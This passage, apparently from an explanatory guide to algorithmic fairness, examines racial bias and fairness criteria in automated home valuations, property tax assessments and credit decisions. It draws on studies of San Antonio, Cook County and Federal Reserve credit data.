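The best-known AVM is the Zestimate, which the property website Zillow shows to the public. Almajed and colleagues cite two studies of it: a 2019 study by Guangli Lu, which found relatively little racial bias, and a 2020 study by Shuyi Yu, which concluded that using it could reduce racial bias in the housing market. Sale prices are a less independent test of a public estimate, because the estimate can influence them. If sellers base their asking prices on the Zestimate and buyers accept those prices, an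 estimate that was too low may appear to have been right.

### Six models in San Antonio

Almajed and colleagues tested both independence and separation on data for 232,057 homes in San Antonio, Texas. Their models used five physical features of each home, such as its area and number of bedrooms, and 52 features of its neighbourhood, including income, employment, education and housing. Race and ethnicity were not inputs. The researchers trained the models on 2021 data and tested them on 2023 data. They defined the privileged group in three ways:

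| Privileged group | Homes in the group | Other homes |
|---|---|---|
| Areas with a white majority | 226,164 | 5,893 |
| Areas with a non-Hispanic majority | 70,526 | 161,531 |
| Areas with a non-Hispanic white majority | 66,693 | 165,364 |

The models predicted the percentage by which each home's value would change in a year, rather than the value itself, because price levels already differed between neighbourhoods. Independence is a more reasonable demand here than it would be for price levels, as actual growth was similar across groups. The cumulative distributions of growth for non-Hispanic white areas and the rest differed by at most 5 percentage points. Accurate predictions therefore need not violate independence much.

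Most of the models did so anyway. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a gap of 57 points. The LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, had the smallest gap, at 10 points. As with the premiums of $500 and $501, a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that predicted growth differed by much. Almajed and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on neighbourhood features related to race. In XGBoost, another model built from decision trees, the unemployment rate was the most important feature, and the share of rented homes was among the top five.

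They then tried two corrections. One adjusted the features before training to remove their linear correlation with the group. The other used the method from *Fair Regression*, which enforces independence during training. The table compares non-Hispanic white areas with the rest. Its last three columns measure departures from separation by maximal correlation, with 0 meaning no disparity:

| Model | Independence gap, original | Features adjusted | Parity enforced | Separation measure, original | Features adjusted | Parity enforced |
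|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 39 points | 44 | 14 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Random forest | 57 points | 72 | 66 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 44 points | 45 | 25 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| TabNet | 29 points | 34 | 69 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| LSTM | 10 points | 6 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| GRU | 15 points | 6 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Adjusting the features made little overall difference. Enforcing parity helped XGBoost, the multi-layer perceptron and the GRU, but made the random forest and TabNet worse on both criteria. The models' typical error fell slightly on average, so the improvements did not generally reduce accuracy.

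Almajed and colleagues reported that enforcing parity improved median independence by about 23% and median separation by about 6%. These figures match the average percentage falls in the medians of their four independence measures and two separation measures. The measures have different scales, so these averages are hard to interpret. For example, one density ratio, for which 1 means no disparity, fell from 1.17 to 1.04. This counts as an 11% improvement, although it removed about three quarters of the ratio's distance from 1.

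The medians also don't show the cases where the method failed. Across all models and group definitions, the average density ratio for separation rose from 1.26 to 1.46. The method enforced independence, so any improvement in separation was a by-product. An auditor who cared about separation would do better to target it directly.

The comparison by race is the least certain because only 2.5% of the homes were outside white-majority areas. XGBoost showed a 31-point gap by race on one measure but no disparity on maximal correlation.

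A more serious limitation for mortgages is that Almajed and colleagues treated the county appraisal district's values, which are set for property tax, as true market values. Suppose the district records a home worth $200,000 at $160,000 every year. A model that perfectly predicts growth in the recorded value will satisfy separation, but the home will remain undervalued by 20%. The study therefore shows that corrections can help some models and harm others, but it can't show whether the homes in any neighbourhood were valued correctly.

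### When the sale price may itself be unfair

Using sale prices as the outcome would solve that problem only if the prices were sound. If buyers avoid black neighbourhoods out of prejudice, prices there will be too low, and a perfectly accurate AVM will reproduce those low prices while satisfying separation.

In 2018, Andre Perry, Jonathan Rothwell and David Harshbarger of the Brookings Institution tried to measure such a loss. They compared typical home values across neighbourhoods within the same metropolitan areas. After they controlled for 23 factors, including the number of rooms, the age of homes, school test scores, commuting times and access to shops, the gap in values shrank from 55% to 23%. They estimated the remaining gap at $48,000 a home, or $156 billion in total.

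Brookings announced at the time that racial bias caused this gap. It was more careful about the cause in its later brief, writing "We don't know with any precision", but it still considered discrimination the best available explanation.

AEI repeated the analysis with the same data and added measures of residents' finances:

| Controls added to the original 23 | Gap in Zillow list prices per square foot | Gap in home values from the census |
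|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 22.3% |
| Average credit score | 5.1% | 12.8% |
| Share of home buyers borrowing alone | 14.6% | 13.7% |
| Both | 1.9% | 7.6% |

With more detailed credit scores, the gap in list prices disappeared, with an estimate of 0.3%. The confidence interval printed beside that estimate, −0.1% to −10.1%, does not contain it and is identical to the interval for the less detailed scores, so it looks like a copying error. AEI did not report the gap in census values with the detailed scores, which might have reduced it further.

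Peter also presented results for 465 neighbourhoods that were at least 97.5% white. After the same 23 controls, prices were 29% lower where the average credit score was 675 than where it was 750. AEI argued that racial bias could not explain this gap, so the controls must have missed something related to residents' social and economic status. Brookings correctly replied that a class effect in white neighbourhoods doesn't rule out a racial effect elsewhere, but the result still undermines the idea that race accounts for everything the 23 controls leave unexplained.

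Both sides were testing conditional independence, but they disagreed about which features to hold fixed. Brookings objected to the credit score because its formula was secret and might take race into account. AEI cited a Federal Reserve report finding that the information in credit scores did not act as a substitute for race. Brookings also objected to holding fixed whether an applicant borrowed alone, because this was related to race. Among approved applicants, 70% of black applicants had no co-applicant, compared with 50% of white applicants. When Brookings held fixed its own measures of income, education and wealth, it found gaps of 15% to 29%.

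Whether to control for credit scores depends on what we want to know. Neighbours' credit scores are not part of what a buyer gets, but they may indicate things the data omit, such as how well people maintain their homes. The scores may also be partly a result of the discrimination in question. If low prices leave black owners with less wealth to fall back on, they may miss more payments and have lower scores, and controlling for the scores would then hide some of the harm. AEI accepts that lower social and economic status reflects "a legacy of past racism". If its result is correct, discrimination still affects prices, but mainly through residents' finances.

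AEI also argued that black buyers would surely take advantage of a 23% discount on identical homes. In 2019, only 13% of black borrowers with incomes above 120% of the local median bought in majority-black neighbourhoods. But buyers don't gain from a lower price if they expect to sell at the same discount later, and families may also avoid places where past discrimination has left worse schools. The borrowers' choices suggest that the neighbourhoods differ in ways the controls missed, but they don't show how much of the price gap those differences explain.

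Two further findings support Brookings. After controls for income and education, the gap was 3% for Hispanic neighbourhoods and 23% for black ones, although the two groups had similar economic status. In an experiment that Brookings cites, researchers showed people hypothetical homes and randomly varied the neighbourhood's racial make-up. White participants were roughly 60% less likely to choose a home in a black or Hispanic neighbourhood than in a white one, even with crime and school quality held constant. The experiment is better evidence of prejudice than a gap that remains after statistical controls, but it does not measure how far prices fall, which also depends on how many other buyers are willing to pay more.

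Discrimination therefore probably has some effect on prices, but the evidence does not establish how large it is. If AEI is right that residents' finances explain nearly all of the gap, the sale price is a reasonable standard for judging valuations, and the remedy is to raise incomes and wealth. If Brookings is right, the market undervalues homes in black neighbourhoods by about a fifth compared with the same homes elsewhere, and neither separation nor sufficiency can detect this.

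Even then, a lender should not simply add the missing value back. Suppose a home would sell for $300,000 in a white neighbourhood but sells for 23% less, or $231,000, in a black one. In a purchase, a corrected value of $300,000 would not increase the loan, because the lender uses the lower of the price and the valuation. In a refinancing at 80% of the home's value, the owner can borrow $184,800 at the market price. At the corrected value the owner could borrow $240,000, but would then owe $9,000 more than the home could sell for. The lower market price does harm the owner, but unless buyers also began to pay more, a higher valuation would only let the owner take on more debt.

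For mortgages, then, the market price is the right standard even if prejudice has lowered it, and separation is the right test of how valuers treat sellers. But appraisals also affect prices. Sellers who expect a low appraisal may accept less from the start, so the contract price already includes some of the bias that an auditor is trying to measure. Brookings estimated that appraisal bias explains between 9% and 19% of the shortfall in home values in black neighbourhoods. On its figures, homes there would still sell for about 20% less than similar homes elsewhere if that bias were removed entirely.

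## Which criterion suits property tax assessments?

A high valuation helps a homeowner who is refinancing, but it also raises property tax. Equitable Growth's *Misvaluations in local property tax assessments* gives the example of a town that taxes homes at 1% of their value. The owner of a home worth $200,000 should pay $2,000 a year. If the assessor values the home at $300,000, the bill is $3,000.

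Most American local governments aim to tax homes in proportion to market value. An official, usually at the county level, estimates what every home would sell for, and the government applies one rate to all the estimates, apart from exemptions for groups such as the elderly. Many governments decide how much to spend and then divide that sum by the total value of local property to get the rate. An owner's bill therefore depends on how the assessor values other homes too. Suppose a town needs $7,000 from three homes:

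| Sale price | Valuation | Valuation ratio | Tax in proportion to price | Actual tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $120,000 | 1.20 | $1,000 | $1,235 |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | 1.00 | $2,000 | $2,059 |
| $400,000 | $360,000 | 0.90 | $4,000 | $3,706 |

The assessor valued the middle home correctly, but its owner still pays $59 too much because the owner of the most expensive home pays too little. But if the assessor had valued all three homes at 80% of their prices, the tax rate would have risen and every tax bill would have been correct. Some places set such a ratio on purpose. Georgia requires assessments to be 40% of market value, and Cook County, which contains Chicago, uses 10%.

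A proportional tax therefore needs equal valuation ratios. Assessors use the term vertical equity for the requirement that ratios not rise or fall with home value. The three assessments above violate it and are regressive, because the cheapest home has the highest ratio.

### Why separation is not enough

Independence would defeat the purpose of the tax. In the earlier example, homes sell for an average of $400,000 in neighbourhood a and $250,000 in neighbourhood b. Under Model 3, which enforced independence, a 1% tax would average $3,250 in both. This is 19% less than a proportional tax would take in a and 30% more than it would take in b.

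Separation does much better but still divides the tax somewhat unfairly. Model 2, which ignored the neighbourhood, satisfied separation exactly, but it pulled every valuation towards the overall average, which overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones. Neighbourhood b has more of the cheap homes, so it pays 3.3% more than its share of the tax, while neighbourhood a pays 2.1% less.

Taxes based on Model 1, which took the neighbourhood into account, would raise the right total from each neighbourhood. But owners in neighbourhood a would pay more than owners of equally priced homes in neighbourhood b.

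An assessor could avoid both problems by using the signal about each home as its valuation, without pulling it towards any average. The noise in the signal averages out to zero at every price:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total valuations ÷ total prices, in a | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Total valuations ÷ total prices, in b | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Average ratio of homes that sold for 250, in a / b | 1.12 / 1.00 | 1.03 / 1.03 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
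| Average ratio of homes that sold for 350, in a / b | 1.03 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Typical error (root mean square) | 33.5 | 35.4 | 37.5 |

The last column meets the requirement that suits a property tax. With V for the valuation, P for the price and c for some constant, the average ratio must be the same at every price and in every group:

E[V ÷ P | P, A] = c

Separation allows the average assessment ratio to change with price, as long as it changes the same way for every group. If one group owns cheaper homes, a ratio that falls as price rises will overtax that group. Basing assessments on the signal alone prevents this but makes the random errors in individual bills larger.

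### The assessors' measures

The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), a professional body, publishes measures for checking assessments against sales. The table gives three from its *Standard on Ratio Studies*, adopted in 2013, and applies them to the three homes above:

| Measure | Definition | Three homes | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of dispersion (COD) | Average distance of the ratios from the median ratio, as a percentage of the median | 10% | 5% to 15% in older or mixed areas |
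| Price-related differential (PRD) | Mean ratio ÷ (total valuations ÷ total prices) | 1.06 | 0.98 to 1.03 |
| Price-related bias (PRB) | Proportional change in the ratio when a home's value doubles | −0.17 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

The COD measures how widely the ratios scatter, regardless of which homes have the high ones. The assessments of these three homes are plainly regressive but still pass on that measure. A very low COD can also be a sign of sales chasing, in which some assessors revalue homes that have just sold to match their prices and leave the rest alone. This makes the assessments look far better than they are.

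The PRD divides the mean ratio by a weighted average ratio. The mean counts every home equally and is 1.033 here. The weighted average is total valuations divided by total prices, $680,000 ÷ $700,000 or 0.971, which gives more expensive homes more weight. If those homes have lower ratios, the weighted average is lower than the mean and the PRD is above 1. A few very expensive sales can distort the PRD.

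The PRB is the slope of a line fitted to the ratios. If r is a home's ratio, m is the median ratio and V* is an estimate of the home's value, the line is:

(r − m) ÷ m = constant + PRB × log₂(V* ÷ median V*)

A PRB of −0.045 means that assessment ratios fall by 4.5% each time value doubles, because a doubling raises the base-2 logarithm by one. IAAO considers vertical inequity unacceptable when the PRB's whole 95% confidence interval lies outside the range from −0.10 to 0.10.

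IAAO's draft revision of its *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026) would rely mainly on a new measure, the Vertical Equity Indicator (VEI). In large samples, the VEI is the median ratio for the most valuable tenth of homes minus the median ratio for the least valuable tenth, as a percentage of the overall median. The proposed acceptable range is −10% to 10%. The draft still needs approval from IAAO's board, according to the *Standard on Ratio Studies Summary of Changes* (2026).

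### How noisy prices can make fair assessments look regressive

All these measures divide by a sale price, but one sale is only a rough guide to a home's market value. The price also depends on the particular buyer's and seller's preferences and negotiating skill. Suppose an assessor correctly values two homes at $200,000 each. One sells for $180,000 and the other for $220,000, so their ratios of assessed value to sale price are 1.11 and 0.91. The home that sold for less has the higher ratio, so the assessments look regressive even though both are correct.

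The size of this illusion depends on the amount of noise. Suppose the logarithms of market values have a standard deviation of 0.5, and sale prices add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, or roughly 20%. If every valuation is exactly right, the slope of the log ratio on the log price is:

−0.2² ÷ (0.5² + 0.2²) = −0.14

The ratio then seems to fall by 9% each time the price doubles, well beyond the 5% limit that the IAAO prefers. With noise of 10%, it would seem to fall by 2.6%.

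Ranking homes by their valuations would create the opposite illusion. A home that the assessor overvalued has both a high valuation and a high ratio, so random errors make assessments look progressive, with higher ratios for dearer homes. The PRB therefore uses the average of the two as its estimate of value:

V* = ½ × (sale price + valuation ÷ median ratio)

Noise in prices and errors in valuations now bias the slope in opposite directions, and the two biases roughly cancel if the noise and errors are equally large. If only the prices are noisy, using the average removes about half of the spurious regressivity. In the example with 20% noise, the apparent fall shrinks from 9% to about 5%. A PRB just outside the accepted range is therefore weak evidence of regressivity when sale prices are very noisy.

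### Racial gaps in the tax burden

Comparing ratios by race avoids this problem, because an owner's race is not calculated from the sale price and random noise averages out within each group. Avenancio-León and Howard (2022), in *The Assessment Gap*, made this comparison for most of the United States by matching property records to mortgage records that give the seller's race and ethnicity. They compared owners only within areas where the same set of local governments taxed every home, so differences in tax rates or public services could not explain the results.

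The average valuation ratio was 9.8% higher for black and Hispanic owners than for white owners, and 12.7% higher for black owners alone. The median minority homeowner paid an extra $300 to $390 a year. In a county at the 90th percentile of the gap, the average black owner had a ratio 27% higher and paid an extra $790.

Differences between neighbourhoods accounted for just over half of the gap. Assessments reflected a home's own features about as well as market prices did, but they responded much less than prices did to the features of its surroundings. Model 2 has the same defect, since it ignores the neighbourhood and overvalues homes in b. If buyers pay less for homes in segregated minority areas and assessors do not fully account for this, owners there pay too much tax even if no assessor intends it.

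The rest of the gap arose among neighbours. Within areas of about 1,200 people, minority owners' ratios were still 5% to 6% higher. This is surprising because most assessors don't know an owner's race. Appeals are one likely cause. In Cook County, minority owners were less likely than others to appeal, less likely to win if they did, and typically got smaller reductions when they won.

Avenancio-León and Howard compared repeated sales of the same homes and found that Black and Hispanic sellers received 2% to 3% more. Low sale prices therefore don't explain their high assessment-to-price ratios, and the true gap may be slightly larger than the measured one. Differences in the homes explained almost none of the gap.

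This test does not measure whether prejudice makes prices in black neighbourhoods too low. If prejudice does lower them, the owners' complaint is stronger for a tax on market value. An owner who would receive less for a home because of its neighbourhood should at least pay correspondingly less tax on it.

### When accuracy and equity improve together

If assessors could predict every sale price exactly, every ratio would be 1 and the tax would be proportional. When predictions are imperfect, the relationship between accuracy and proportionality is less obvious. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studied it using 26 million sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2023, covering about 95% of American counties.

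They found that 98% of counties had regressive assessments. But this figure counts every county where the log ratio fell as the log price rose, however slightly, and noise in sale prices would make the slope negative in most counties even if their assessments were perfect. The finding that counties with more accurate assessments also tended to have less regressive ones is stronger evidence.

Smith and colleagues then tested the effect of giving a model more information. For each of 2,059 counties, they trained one model on three features of each home, including floor area and year built, and another on every available feature. Both models also took into account when each sale took place. Accuracy and equity both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of these. Price noise is unlikely to explain this result, since both models used the same sale prices.

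A second test added census data on neighbourhoods, such as income, education and unemployment, to the assessments that counties already used. This changed both accuracy and equity significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties. The two rarely conflicted in those counties, since both improved in 229 of them, while in the other nine one improved and the other worsened.

A short result in *Fair Property Tax* (2026), a study of Cook County, helps to explain why. Suppose a model makes the most accurate possible prediction of the log price from a home's features, X. The covariance between its log error and the log price is then:

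Cov(log V − log P, log P) = −E[Var(log P | X)]

The right-hand side is the negative of the price variation that the features leave unexplained. Unless the features explain everything, the covariance is negative and the assessments look regressive. New information that explains more of the variation makes the predictions more accurate and brings the covariance closer to zero. In the two-neighbourhood example, adding each home's neighbourhood to the features turns Model 2 into Model 1. The typical error falls from 35.4 to 33.5, and the slope of the error on price moves from −0.111 to −0.100.

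Without new information, making the most accurate model less regressive increases its error. Using the signal alone brings the slope to zero but raises the typical error to 37.5.

Accuracy can also improve in ways that make the tax less equitable. A successful appeal against an excessive valuation makes it more accurate, but owners of expensive homes appeal more often. Smith and colleagues report that in Cook County between 2021 and 2023, owners in the top fifth of sale prices appealed at four times the rate of those in the bottom fifth. Appeals therefore correct many excessive valuations of expensive homes while leaving those of cheap homes unchanged, which shifts more of the tax onto the owners of cheap homes.

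### Reducing regressivity in Cook County

Cook County has been a testing ground for better assessments since an investigation exposed widespread regressivity there. From 2021 its assessor valued homes across the county with LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. *Achieving Fairness and Accuracy in Regressive Property Taxation* (Candogan, Han and Lu, 2023) proposes splitting homes into segments by their previous valuations, training a separate model for each segment and blending the results. It reports that this made the county's 2022 model more accurate and less regressive.

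Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Property Tax*, instead kept a single LightGBM model and changed what it minimises during training. The usual aim is to minimise the average squared log error. They added a penalty based on C, the covariance between log error and log price:

average squared log error + (ρ ÷ 2) × C²

The number ρ sets the strength of the penalty. When C is negative, the penalty pushes valuations down for homes with below-average prices and up for the others. From this penalty they also derived a second method, which gives more weight to errors at both ends of the market. Each squared error is multiplied by:

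1 + ρ × (log P − average log P)²

At the setting they chose for this method, ρ was 0.954. At that setting, an error on a home that sold for a quarter of the typical price counts about 2.8 times as much as the same error on a typical home.

They trained the models on 344,607 sales and tested them on 38,290 later ones. They then retrained on both sets and tested again on 26,641 sales from 2025. R² is the share of the variation in prices that a model explains:

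| | No penalty | Covariance penalty | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRB, held-out sales | −0.088 | −0.062 | −0.045 |
| PRB, 2025 sales | −0.103 | −0.075 | −0.062 |
| VEI, held-out sales | −26% | −18% | −13% |
| R², held-out sales | 0.893 | 0.900 | 0.897 |
| Typical log error, held-out sales | 0.289 | 0.290 | 0.298 |

Weighting the errors cut the PRB by about 49% on the held-out sales and brought it just inside IAAO's accepted range, while R² hardly changed. On the 2025 sales, the PRB fell by 39% but stayed outside the range. All the models valued most homes below their sale prices, and the small rise in R² came partly from a change in the overall level of the valuations, so it is not evidence of better predictions.

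The typical log error rose by 3.1% on the held-out sales and 1.7% on the 2025 sales. Log error matters more for a tax than R² does, because it treats a 20% mistake on a cheap home much like a 20% mistake on a mansion, while R² is based on errors in dollars and so depends mostly on expensive homes. At this setting, slightly larger random errors for some owners seem a reasonable exchange for a less regressive tax, but stronger penalties reduce accuracy more. When Acevedo Villena and colleagues stretched the original model's valuations far enough to remove the average trend in their validation data, R² on the held-out sales fell to 0.806.

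The correction was also incomplete. With weighted errors, the cheapest thirtieth of the held-out sales still had a median ratio of 1.53. Part of that excess is probably an artifact of sorting by price, which picks out homes that happened to sell cheaply, but the result also shows that the average can improve while large errors remain at one end of the market.

Acevedo Villena and colleagues warn that "zero covariance does not establish fairness". Even perfect valuations have a negative covariance if sale prices are noisy, so forcing it to zero would overcorrect. In the earlier example with 10% noise, valuations would have to be spread out 4% more on the log scale. A home worth twice the typical value would then be overvalued by nearly 3%, and one worth half the typical value would be undervalued by about as much. The tax is truly regressive only if some of the unexplained variation reflects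 things that buyers know and assessors don't, such as the condition of a kitchen, and the same data can't show how much of it does and how much is noise.

In each of eight other counties, both methods reduced regressivity and raised the log error. The assessor's public software now offers the covariance penalty as an option, but the published results come from a research version of the model. They do not show how the penalty would change actual tax bills, which also depend on later reviews, appeals and exemptions.

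### What price cannot show about race

Because black and Hispanic owners have cheaper homes on average, making the tax less regressive will usually narrow the racial gap too. But ratios can differ by race even when they don't differ by price. Suppose that at every price, half the homes are in black neighbourhoods with a ratio of 1.1 and half are in white neighbourhoods with a ratio of 0.9. The average ratio is 1 at every price, so the covariance penalty would have nothing to correct. The COD is 10%, the PRD is 1 and the PRB is close to zero, all within the accepted ranges. Yet owners in black neighbourhoods pay 22% more tax per dollar of value.

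A milder form of this happens in practice. Avenancio-León and Howard compared neighbourhoods with similar home values in five price groups, from the cheapest to the most expensive. In every group, overassessment increased with the share of black or Hispanic residents.

Equity by price and equity by race can even call for different policies. Caps on how fast assessments can grow shift tax from homes that have risen quickly in value to those that have risen slowly, and they stop an assessor from fully correcting low valuations. But in *Assessment Caps and the Racial Assessment Gap* (2022), Avenancio-León and Howard found that caps were associated with smaller racial gaps, partly because prices had risen slightly faster for black and Hispanic owners than for others in the same area.

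Better information about neighbourhoods appears to help. In Smith and colleagues' test with census data, average assessments fell in areas where more than about 30% of residents were black and tended to rise elsewhere, although the data did not include race. Accuracy improved in both kinds of area. However, these are area averages, and the data don't identify who owned each home, so the reductions in a mostly black area could have gone mainly to white owners.

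An assessor who wants to know whether the tax is fair by race therefore has to compare ratios by race, both overall and among homes of similar value. The overall comparison shows whether a group pays more than its share, and the comparison at similar values shows whether the general overvaluation of cheap homes fully explains the difference. The Cook County study's main equity measures all compare homes by value, so they don't show whether halving the PRB narrowed the gap in ratios between black and white owners of equally valuable homes.

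## What happens when a criterion is enforced?

The covariance penalty tested in Cook County changes how a model learns. Developers can also enforce a criterion by changing the data before training or by adjusting the model's decisions afterwards. *Classification* compares the strengths of all three approaches.

The most thorough way to change the data is to transform the features until, taken together, they carry no information about the group. Any model trained only on the new features will satisfy independence, because no calculation can recover information that the features lack. Other developers can reuse the transformed data for different predictions. Removing all the information is hard, however, and the partial removal tried in San Antonio made little overall difference.

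A milder method, reweighting, leaves the features unchanged but gives some training cases more weight than others. In the loan example, 60% of group a and 30% of group b would repay, so a model can gain accuracy by inferring an applicant's group. To counter this, the developer could weight people who repaid by 0.75 in group a and 1.5 in group b, and people who defaulted by about 1.38 in group a and 0.79 in group b. Both groups then have a repayment rate of 45% in the weighted data, so group membership alone no longer predicts repayment. But reweighting doesn't guarantee that the trained model will satisfy any fairness criterion.

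Enforcing a criterion during training can produce the most accurate model that satisfies it, because training can balance accuracy against the constraint across all features at once. But the developer needs the raw data and control over training, and most methods work only for particular kinds of model. Results can also be uneven, as they were in San Antonio.

Adjusting decisions afterwards requires only each person's score and group, plus enough past outcomes to estimate error rates, so a bank can do it with a score bought from another company. But the bank would then be openly applying different rules to different groups, which may be illegal.

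### Adjusting decisions after training

The simplest adjustment is a separate threshold for each group. To satisfy independence, the lender in the loan example could keep accepting 56% of group a and lower the threshold for group b until it accepted 56% there too. The 560 people it accepted from group b might include 270 who would repay and 290 who would not. The false positive rate in group b would rise from 20% to 41%, so the new decisions would violate separation.

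Separation is harder to enforce because two rates have to match. Hardt and colleagues solved this problem with ROC curves, which show a group's error rates at every threshold:

1. Draw the ROC curve for each group.
2. Find the region that lies under all the curves and above the diagonal, where decisions are no better than chance. Every group can reach any point in this region.
3. Choose the point in the region with the lowest expected cost, given the cost of each kind of error.
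4. If the point lies on a group's curve, use the threshold that produces it. If it lies below the curve, use two thresholds. Accept everyone above the higher one, reject everyone below the lower one, and accept a fixed share of the people in between at random.

The lottery in the last step works because mixing two thresholds at random gives error rates between those of the two.

The calibrated score from the earlier example, which has only two values, shows what this involves. Two thirds of group a and one sixth of group b have a score of 80%, and everyone else has a score of 20%. Suppose that each group has 1,000 applicants and that a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, so that profit is the number of repaid loans minus the number of defaults. The most profitable policies under each criterion are:

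| Policy | Accepted in a, score 80% / 20% | Accepted in b, score 80% / 20% | True positive rate, a / b | False positive rate, a / b | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 89% / 44% | 33% / 5% | 500 |
| Equal opportunity | 50% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 44% / 44% | 17% / 5% | 300 |
| Separation | 60% / 0% | 100% / 16% | 53% / 53% | 20% / 20% | 260 |
| Independence, fewest loans | 25% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 22% / 44% | 8% / 5% | 200 |
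| Independence, most loans | 100% / 0% | 100% / 60% | 89% / 78% | 33% / 62% | 200 |

Under separation, the lender rejects 40% of the people in group a who have an 80% chance of repaying, while accepting 16% of the people in group b who have a 20% chance. Equal opportunity costs the lender less, but here it doesn't help group b, because the lender satisfies it by turning away half of the strong applicants in group a. Independence leaves the lender indifferent between cutting loans to group a and making 500 extra loans to group b, most of which would default. A criterion that only requires equal rates doesn't determine which group's rate will change.

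(With a score that has many values, equal opportunity needs no lottery, because the lender can find a threshold in each group that gives the right true positive rate.)

If the original score is ideal, meaning as accurate as the features and group membership allow, the method gives the best possible decisions that satisfy separation, and retraining could not improve them. Hardt and colleagues also proved that a score close to the ideal one increases the expected loss only slightly. If no error has a loss greater than 1, the increase is at most 2√2 × d. Here d is the largest difference, for any group, outcome and threshold, between the shares of people above that threshold on the actual and ideal scores. If d is 0.01, the expected loss rises by at most 0.03. According to *Classification*, models built from many decision trees often come close to the ideal score on tables with far more rows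 than columns.

Even the best decisions that satisfy separation may be poor if one group's outcomes are hard to predict. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend investing in better features and data first, and adjusting decisions only when that is no longer possible.

### What each policy costs a lender

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using data from the Federal Reserve. They imagined a lender that breaks even at a score where 82% of people avoid serious arrears, and calculated how much profit it would keep under five policies:

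| Policy | Rule for the four racial groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Each group has its own most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Separation | Equal true and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Independence | Equal acceptance rates | 69.8% |

Under the first two policies, black people who would have paid on time found it much harder to qualify than white or Asian people who would have. Under independence, they found it easier. Separation cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores were most accurate for white people, and the lender could not use that extra accuracy. Separation also made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers of every race.

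*Classification* repeats the exercise for the 174,047 people in the Federal Reserve data who had both a score and a recorded outcome. It compares four policies, leaving out equal opportunity, and assumes that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, but gives no profit figures of its own. When the lender maximised profit, the true positive rate for Asian people was twice the rate for black people. Under independence, the false positive rate for black people was more than three times the rate for Asian people.

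The order of the policies is more informative than the exact percentages. Both analyses used only summary statistics, which were enough to adjust thresholds but not to retrain the score. Retraining might have satisfied the criteria at a lower cost. Both analyses also measured whether people fell behind on any account. At the cutoff that Hardt and colleagues used, 18% did, but only about 2% would default on a particular new loan.

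### How enforcement affects later credit scores

These calculations measure what a criterion costs the lender. Enforcing a criterion can also hurt borrowers, because someone who defaults on a loan ends up with a worse credit record. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models this by assuming that repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then raises someone's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs that chance to be at least 80% to break even.

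Borrowers whose chance lies between 67% and 80% would therefore benefit from loans that the bank has no reason to make. A criterion that raises a group's acceptance rate slightly will reach these people, but one that raises it too far will reach people whom a loan is likely to harm. Suppose a group consists of five equal parts, with repayment chances of 90%, 75%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and the bank lends to the most reliable people first:

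| Share of the group accepted | Average change in the group's scores |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 40% | +14.3 |
| 60% | +11.3 |
| 80% | −0.8 |
| 100% | −21.8 |

Without a fairness constraint, the bank would accept 20% of this group. The group would gain if the bank had to match another group's rate of 40%, but at a rate of 80% it would end up worse off than if none of its members had received a loan.

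In the loan example, under the same assumptions, the original decisions would lower group b's scores by an average of 3 points, while accepting 56% of the group would lower them by an average of 23 points.

Liu and colleagues proved that both independence and equal opportunity can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. The risk of lending too much is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank will then keep the common rate close to the one most profitable for the majority. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if the bank already accepts a larger share of that group's good applicants than of the majority's, even though it accepts a smaller share of the group overall.

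They then simulated lending to black and white borrowers using the Federal Reserve scores. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, independence lowered the average score of black borrowers. Equal opportunity did not, and had a similar effect to maximising profit. When a default cost ten times as much, neither criterion lowered the average. At that ratio the bank needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it denies loans to many more people who would benefit from one.

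The case for both criteria is stronger if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, since some of the extra loans then go to people who were already good risks. But the simulation covers only one round of lending, and it assumes gains of 75 points, losses of 150 points and that rejection does no harm. It therefore shows that equal acceptance rates can backfire, but not how often they do.

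Liu and colleagues suggested an alternative: choosing the lending policy that raises the disadvantaged group's scores most for a given loss of profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) describes a training algorithm that keeps the probability of producing a model with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user sets.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compared lending policies before and after their decisions had changed the population. They found that a policy that seems to sacrifice profit for fairness can eventually be both fairer and more profitable. If the aim is to help the worst-off group without lowering anyone's acceptance rate, this happens when lending to disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point makes them less costly to the lender in future than rejecting them would.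 If the aim is to equalise the groups, the lender may also accept fewer people from the advantaged group, so its gain from one group has to exceed its loss from the other.

However, a gain for the lender does not necessarily make borrowers better off. Valdrighi and colleagues showed that a lender whose goal is accurate classification can get better results when borrowers become less able to repay, because people who will almost certainly default are easy to classify.

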